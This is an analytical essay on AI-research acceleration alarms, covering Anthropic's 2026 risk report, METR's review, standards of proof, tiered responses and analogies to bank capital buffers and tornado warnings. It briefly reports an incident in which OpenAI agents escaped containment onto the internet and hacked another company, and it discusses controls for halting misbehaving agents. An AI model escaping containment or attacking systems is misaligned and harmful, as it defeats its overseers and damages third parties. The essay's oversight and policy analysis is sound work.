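Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. The public version described research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reported that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty.

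*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

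That criticism seems right. Both descriptions fit an estimate of 1.97, but a reader who sees only "not yet" will assume the estimate was well below 2. Anthropic could reply that it had a reason to think the estimate was too high, and that the policy's test is whether the pace has doubled, not whether it has nearly doubled. But the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2 revealed nothing about how the company trains its models, and it was the one outsiders most needed.

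In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This wording is hard to reconcile with the policy, which only requires that Anthropic expect a doubling. If Anthropic expected one, it had arguably met that condition already, but "may" is weaker than "expect". Companies can be sued for leaving known risks out of an S-1, so the warning might reflect legal caution as much as a new measurement.

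METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the danger is still low.

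A day later, Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted evidence. Within a week, Anthropic had said it "may imminently" cross the threshold, its outside reviewer had said a crossing was "plausible" as early as July, and Cotra had concluded that it had "already" happened.

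### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR based its review on a larger investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

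METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

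Assuming that points on the index rise with the logarithm of effective compute, METR's estimate of 1.9 would mean 65-fold progress in a year in Anthropic's example, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of a full doubling. The ends of the interval would mean 27-fold and about 470-fold, so the gap between the estimate and the threshold is far smaller than the uncertainty.

Other ways of analysing the same data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own data suggest, in which case its speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', which would not be a reason to lower the estimate.

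The speed-up figure also depends on which months are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had put it at about 1.7 in the launch document for a Haiku model, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though they saw "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant to the last part of Anthropic's definition, which requires the trend to point towards even greater acceleration.

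The baseline pace could be too high or too low. Anthropic's definition requires a baseline period without significant AI contributions, but METR's runs to October 2025, when Claude was already writing a good deal of Anthropic's code. If AI had already raised the pace by then, the true factor is higher than 1.9. METR also says that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

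### How sure must a company be?

Anthropic's policy does not state how strong the evidence of a doubling in pace has to be. The cause only has to be "plausible", but Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling itself, which could mean anything from a reasonable suspicion to near-certainty. Most of the disagreement in November was about this omission rather than the data.

An earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company had to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold, or else act as though they might have crossed it. The version before that specified a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level, which Anthropic dropped because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise figure. Under the July 2026 text, the threshold is met "if we determine" that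 it is, so the default under uncertainty is now to carry on.

OpenAI took the opposite approach to its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In July 2026 one of its models exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this was not Critical, "OpenAI needs to say much more about what's going on". The article also includes the view that the threshold might require a more severe type of flaw. For a newer model, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It did not have to prove that the model had them, so the dispute about which flaws count mattered much less.

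METR's interval, which runs from 21% below its estimate of 1.9 to 47% above it, lets us calculate how much the burden of proof matters for Anthropic. Suppose every estimate of the pace has the same proportional uncertainty, the truth is equally likely to lie above or below the estimate, and errors on each side follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. The probability that the pace has doubled would then be 47% for the August indicator of 1.97, 40% for METR's 1.9, and 4% for the estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers. The next table applies four standards of proof.

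| Standard of proof | Lowest estimate that sounds the alarm | At 1.97 (August indicator) | At 1.9 (METR) | At 1.4 (all developers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doubling cannot be ruled out (probability above 2.5%) | 1.36 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Probability of a doubling is at least 30% | 1.80 | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |
| A doubling is more likely than not | 2.00 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A doubling is nearly certain (probability above 97.5%) | 2.53 | Silent | Silent | Silent |

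The same threshold of 2 could trigger the alarm at an estimate of 1.4 or only at 2.5, depending on how much certainty is required. Anthropic's "not yet" in August fits the more-likely-than-not standard, while METR's "plausible" is closer to the 30% rule.

A 30% rule would have triggered an alarm in August, nearly three months before METR published its findings. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, but that would have prevented the alarm only if the company had corrected the estimate to below 1.8. Anthropic would then have had to defend a specific correction, which outsiders could have checked against later data.

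The 40% figure for November is less certain than it looks, because METR's interval doesn't account for the choice between methods of analysis. Giving some weight to the 1.4 estimate lowers the probability, but the 30% rule still triggers the alarm if the 1.9 estimate gets nearly three quarters of the weight or more. METR's overall judgement of "around twice", which also draws on the redacted evidence, would put the probability at about 50%.

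The answer also depends on whether AI alone must double the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the overall pace must reach 2.25 times the original before AI's part amounts to a doubling. The probability of that is only about 20%, so a rule that triggers at 30% would not have triggered. Anthropic's text requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation, but a revision to that phrase could easily change the answer.

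A probability of 30% suits someone who thinks that missing a doubling is about 2.3 times as bad as announcing one that has not happened. Under Anthropic's current policy, a false alarm would in most situations lead to an outside review and some embarrassment. These do little harm, which argues for a probability of 30% or lower. A higher figure would be easier to defend if crossing the threshold stopped all training.

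The standard of proof also affects how much a company gains from measuring well. If the uncertainty doubled, the 30% rule would trigger the alarm at an estimate of 1.6 instead of 1.8, so less precise measurements would trigger it earlier. Under a standard of near-certainty, the same doubling would raise the required estimate from 2.5 to 3.2, and a company could delay the alarm by failing to build harder tests. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the uncertainty may well grow.

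### A company reading its own alarm

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, and the officer also settles how to interpret the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other companies create anyway. The chief executive and the officer can also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

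There is no evidence that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. It published each change with a reason, and admitted in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not play down the danger either. In September, Brinsa reports, he named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. But a company with worse motives could have made the same changes in the same months, and outsiders would have had trouble telling the difference. One remedy would be to delay any new wording until after the next risk report, with the company reporting its result under both the old and new wording in the meantime.

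Outside review is the main check on this process, but the rule for triggering it is circular. Anthropic must commission a full review only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out information that outsiders need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself determines whether a model has crossed, so if it wrongly decides that one has not, it is not required to commission the review most likely to correct the mistake. The trust has been able to request a review since April 2026, which partly closes this gap. The circularity did no harm in the actual case because Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access. By contrast, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* observes that in the launch document for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators.

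The terms of review have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not, and it made no redactions. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it.

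Anthropic used this right on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, since a detailed account of what speeds up Anthropic's research would help competitors speed up theirs. Withholding the material also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

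The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the present acceleration to AI are among the redacted parts. Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. That risk could lead even an honest reviewer to soften its wording.

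Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation and would have accepted the redactions if the investigation had required them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also praises the August report for disclosing alarming facts that the company could have withheld. A company that opens its records gets more criticism than one that does not, and if criticism were the only result, others would learn to keep theirs closed. Still, a company can end voluntary access whenever it chooses, which is one argument for reporting laws. Mowshowitz also endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

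A probability rule would make some of the secrecy less harmful. METR could publish its probabilities that the pace has doubled and that AI is the main cause without revealing any training methods. Anthropic could do the same in every risk report. If the company had written "40%" in August instead of "not yet", readers would have known how close it thought it was to the threshold, and they could have compared its figure with METR's in November.

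## Linking alarm levels to responses

A 40% chance that the pace of progress has doubled justifies some responses but not others. Sending a regulator extra figures every month takes a little staff time, and the company can stop once the danger passes. Halting the company's automated research for a month delays that research and may give a competitor the lead. Under the optimal cut-off rule, a response becomes worthwhile at a lower probability the smaller its burden is relative to the harm it could prevent. A single threshold for both responses would trigger the reporting too late or the halt too easily, so an alarm needs several levels.

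### Three levels

The next table uses the index from the signal detection examples, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and a 10% base rate for an explosion beginning within a year. The cost ratios are illustrative.

| Level | Evidence required | Harm from a false alarm | Cost of a missed month, in false alarms | Tolerable false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer reporting | Probability of an explosion above 5%; one unusual indicator may be enough | Some staff time | 20 | 41% of quiet months |
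| Outside inspection and readiness | Probability above 17%; automation and pace both above trend | Disruption, and a risk of leaked secrets | 5 | 13% of quiet months |
| Limits on automated research | Probability above 50%; inspectors confirm an acceleration caused by AI | Delayed benefits, lost ground to competitors, a chance of abuse | 1 | 1.3% of quiet months, or about once in six years |

The cost ratio falls from 20 to 1 partly because false alarms do more harm. Waiting also becomes safer, because limits can start within days once inspectors are in the building and the company has rehearsed a halt. Someone who thinks a missed month would still be five times as bad as a month of needless limits should impose limits at 17%, along with the inspection.

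An alarm that is on in 41% of quiet months will look broken to most people. It would be simpler to make basic reporting permanent and require more detail when the alarm is on, such as raw test results and the time researchers spend waiting for compute.

Inspection also improves the evidence for imposing limits, the most burdensome response. Suppose inspectors confirm 90% of real accelerations towards an explosion and wrongly confirm 5% of other cases, and their errors are independent of the index's. If limits require both the inspection-level alarm and the inspectors' confirmation, they start in 58% of dangerous months and 0.6% of quiet ones. If limits depend on the index alone, at its strictest setting, those figures are 24% and 1.3%. Even with poor inspectors, who confirm 70% of real cases and 20% of others, limits start in 45% of dangerous months, with the same 66% precision as the strict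 index.

The drawback is that investigations are slow. METR's investigation at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is a third of the time it takes to go from a twofold to a tenfold speed-up in the central case of the full-automation model. It also left wide uncertainty about the pace. Inspectors who already know the company would be faster.

Being ready for an alarm means having a way to halt the work prepared in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work out with data centre operators how to pause specific AI research workloads, and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Clymer and colleagues want companies to have tools that detect AI agents misusing computing power, and a plan for restricting those agents or shutting them down. They describe their own two thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", by which they mean deadlines for having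 safeguards in place. Thresholds for safeguards that take years to build should work this way, because an alarm can only switch on safeguards that already exist.

### The bank capital buffer

Bank regulators already use a graduated alarm. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they agreed that banks should hold extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) when lending grows dangerously fast. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to set the amount. A country's regulator divides all lending to households and companies by GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. The result is the credit gap, G, in percentage points.

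Below a gap of 2, the guide suggests no extra capital. Above 10, it suggests 2.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Between the two marks the requirement rises in a straight line:

$$\text{buffer} = 0.3125\,G - 0.625$$

At a gap of 6, for example, the buffer is 1.25%, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another €1.25 billion of capital.

A sliding scale makes small measurement errors matter less. Suppose AI companies had to reserve a share of their research compute for safety testing and oversight, rising from zero at a speed-up factor of 1.5 to 25% at 3.5. A company at METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would reserve 5%, and a company at exactly 2 would reserve 6.25%, so it would hardly have mattered whether Anthropic had reached 2. Larger errors would still matter, since METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to reserving anything from nothing to 16%.

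Some responses cannot be scaled gradually, because a training run either continues or stops. Buffer increases are also slow, because regulators announce them up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the money. In the central case, the speed-up factor would rise from 1.5 to 3.5 in about seven months, so AI companies would need to plan the reserve beforehand and apply increases within weeks.

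Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, estimate that if European regulators had followed the buffer formula before the last crisis, banks would have held about €289 billion of extra capital in 2006. Governments later spent roughly €240 billion supporting financial institutions. This comparison is encouraging, but it makes the formula look better than it is. The Basel Committee chose the marks of 2 and 10 after the crisis, using data on past banking crises. The total for Europe also overstates the protection, because spare capital in one country's banks does not cover losses in another's.

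### Automatic triggers and judgement

The Basel Committee tells regulators to use the buffer formula as a starting point, apply judgement and explain their decisions. ESRB (2014), a recommendation from the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, likewise says the formula should not set the buffer automatically.

A formula that sets banks' capital buffers from the ratio of lending to GDP can raise them at the wrong time. Suppose lending equals 150% of GDP, and GDP then shrinks by 4%. The ratio rises to 156% although banks have lent nothing more. If the ratio was at its long-term trend before, the formula gives a buffer of about 1.3% in the middle of a recession, when banks most need to keep lending. But regulators can foresee this error and write an exception into the rule. Under the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany*, the previous quarter's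 value stays in force whenever GDP is lower than a year earlier. Designers of an AI alarm could similarly specify in advance how to correct the pace of progress for a large delivery of chips.

In practice, regulators now set the buffers almost entirely by judgement, not by the formula. Döme and Sigmund studied decisions in the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2014 to 2023 and found that neither the formula nor the other indicators regulators are supposed to consider explained the buffers. How a country funds its bank supervision did help explain them, although that is hard to defend as a measure of financial risk.

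But judgement also led some countries to act earlier than the formula required. Of the euro area countries that announced increases in 2018, only France and Slovakia had credit gaps above the lower mark, according to the European Central Bank (2019).

Their caution proved useful in March 2020, when European regulators cut or removed their buffers so that banks could keep lending as the pandemic began. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), who surveyed 33 countries, call the pandemic the first downturn in which regulators used the buffer widely. Many regulators had little to release, because credit gaps had been low or negative for years. Many countries have since adopted a small buffer for normal times, which the European Central Bank describes as earlier activation of the same tool. This supports keeping some AI precautions in place permanently, since an explosion could also start in a way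 that the index does not detect.

For AI, the responses at the reporting and inspection levels should trigger automatically. A false alarm at either level does little harm, and an argument about whether to send inspectors could use up the time they need. Officials should be free to raise the level on their own judgement, but they should have to publish their reasons the same day if they lower it. Bank regulation has a similar one-way rule, under which a bank's home regulator may demand more capital than the country where it lends, but not less.

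Limits on research are harder to automate because a mistake can do serious damage and a formula cannot anticipate every cause of a high reading. One compromise is an automatic 30-day hold that lapses unless officials renew it. With one false alarm every six years, needless holds would take up little more than 1% of research time. Like the Sahm rule's automatic payments, the hold would start without a political negotiation. It would also apply to every company above the threshold, making it harder for a government to spare a favourite.

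### What a pause involves

Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. So a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work, which helps answer opponents' common objection that a pause is impractical.

A pause is easier to justify after a breach of containment than after an acceleration in research. Chan and colleagues describe a breach in July, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A breach is much easier to recognise than an acceleration, and a company can restart once it has fixed the flaw. A company that paused because progress was too fast would have no flaw to fix, and the pressure to restart would grow every week.

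A pause in training would also leave much of the feedback loop running. Existing AI agents could keep designing experiments and improving algorithms, and the company could use all the results as soon as training resumed. To slow an intelligence explosion, the limits have to cover the compute that runs AI research agents. Chan and colleagues also mention limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which would address the acceleration more directly but requires a reliable measure of capability.

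### Standing down

The level for ending a response should be lower than the level for starting it, so that small fluctuations around a single level don't repeatedly start and stop the response. Thermostats use two levels for the same reason. One might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because switching at exactly 20 would make the boiler start and stop all day.

Suppose the alarm turns on when a reading of the speed-up factor reaches 2, the true pace stays at exactly 2, and monthly readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a single threshold, where the alarm also turns off whenever a reading falls below 2, it would switch on or off about six times a year. If it turns off only when a reading falls below 1.7, it switches about once every eight or nine months. If it turns off only after two consecutive readings below 1.7, it stays on for 20 years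 on average, which is appropriate because the pace hasn't slowed. This last rule adds only a short delay when the pace does slow. If the true pace falls to 1.5, the alarm turns off after 2.6 months on average, compared with one month under a single threshold.

A low reading can also result from the response itself. If limits on automated research cut the speed-up factor from 3 to 1.2, lifting them because the factor is 1.2 would let it return to 3. While limits are in force, the pace of research is therefore weak evidence of whether they are still needed. Better evidence would come from small supervised trials of how much the restricted systems speed up research, and from checking whether the company has completed the safeguards it lacked.

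Lifting limits on AI research is closer to releasing banks' capital buffer after a credit boom fades without a crisis, when the Basel Committee allows a gradual release, than to releasing it during a crisis. Regulators raise the buffer slowly but can release it at once, because banks build it up to draw on in a crisis. That release is the emergency response, whereas for AI research the emergency response is to impose the limits.

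If the stand-down level is low, officials may hesitate to impose limits that they will find hard to lift, and companies will fight the limits harder. Expiry dates help, because every extension then requires a new decision. The Basel Committee recommends that regulators who release the countercyclical capital buffer quickly also say how long they expect the release to last. Officials who impose limits on AI research could likewise say how long they expect the limits to last.

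### Do people ignore an alarm after false ones?

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later alarms. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false. Researchers call this share the false alarm ratio, which equals one minus the precision and differs from the false alarm rate. If the index alone triggered each of the three levels in the table, the ratio would be 81% for closer reporting, 64% for inspection and 34% for limits.

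*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas of the United States with different false alarm ratios. It found that, with other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. This is the most worrying result because it concerns actual deaths. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed.

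Surveys can get closer to behaviour. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. A county false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking protective action, equivalent to a drop from an even chance of acting to 45%. Yet people knew little about their local ratio. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, while in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and it is unclear how a ratio that people misjudge so badly could affect what they do.

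A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had. Participants mostly expected to feel relief after a false alarm, and 58% said they would be more likely to heed the next warning.

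Lim and colleagues' margins of error are narrow enough to exclude an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found, so a small sample does not explain the disagreement. But Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of past tornadoes, and about 30% of their participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which left less variation to study.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. They followed a computer's advice less often when it gave nine more false alarms, which made 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt wrong. The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues add that lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance.

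These studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), cited by Lim and colleagues, found that missed tornadoes also lowered trust in the weather service and people's willingness to respond next time. An operator who raises the threshold to protect the alarm's reputation may therefore damage that reputation by missing real events.

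Governments and companies might react more strongly to false alarms than households do. Taking shelter takes a family half an hour, while limits on research could cost a company billions of dollars, and the company would have a motive to cite every false alarm. Tornado warnings are also common enough for people to see some come true, whereas an AI alarm might give several false warnings before its first correct one. But officials can read the reasons behind an alarm and judge whether a false one was a sensible mistake. The road-salting experiment may be the closest comparison, because participants had to weigh advice about a rare danger as an official would. No study has tested any of this with governments facing a danger they have never seen.

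In two experiments reported in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people trusted warnings that stated a probability more than the usual yes-or-no warnings and understood the danger better. Colour codes caused misunderstandings, which is a reason not to label the three levels yellow, orange and red. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism, so the operator should publish what misled it after each false alarm. A false alarm at the reporting level will probably do little damage to trust in the limits level if the operator gives the two levels different names and keeps separate records for them.

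### Who could run the alarm

Whoever runs the alarm needs figures that only the companies have, and existing laws do little to provide them. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act (2025) requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) send the European Commission a report on a model's risks when they bring it to market.

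Chan and colleagues find that existing frameworks either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. Either gap could let an acceleration that should trigger an alarm go unreported. For example, a company could double its pace of progress without any safety incidents, using a model it never brings to market, and a summary of its risk assessments could be accurate without mentioning the faster pace.

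Chan and colleagues propose standard reporting to governments and outside auditors as the remedy. The reports would include the share of research contributions that AI produces, improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would help to estimate the returns to research effort, r, and so how much warning an alarm could give. Chan, Padarath and colleagues single out four measures for confidential reporting to governments: the use of compute, compute's share of spending, AI's role in major decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert their overseers. None of the four tracks the pace of progress, so a government that collected only these could compile an index of automation but not one of acceleration.

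The figures also need to be checked. Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside some AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places resident inspectors at power plants and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency places examiners at large banks. An auditor working at the company every day could see new readings within days, which matters because a three-month delay was enough to change the central case in the simulations from a hit to a miss. Auditors could also confirm a reading without publishing evidence that the company would otherwise redact.

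Embedded auditors may come to see the company's decisions as reasonable after years in the same offices, so they should rotate between companies. They are also hard to recruit, because few people have the necessary skills and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. A leak from an auditor would spread the methods that speed up research.

These problems are a reason to divide the work. Auditors would verify the figures, a small independent body would calculate the indexes and publish the alarm level with its probability, and elected governments would decide whether to extend any limits. The independent body should not depend on the companies for money or access, since a company could withdraw either after an unwelcome alarm. Until a law guarantees access, outsiders can estimate companies' compute use and headcount from public sources, but these estimates could hardly justify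 more than closer reporting.

National laws would still leave part of the world uncovered. An alarm that used only American and European data would miss an acceleration in China, and limits in one country could shift the research to another. Bank regulators faced the same problem and agreed to apply each other's buffers, so a foreign bank cannot undercut local ones by holding less capital against the same loans. No such agreement exists for AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries begin with norms for reporting early-warning indicators and sharing information about incidents, while researchers develop ways to verify stricter agreements.
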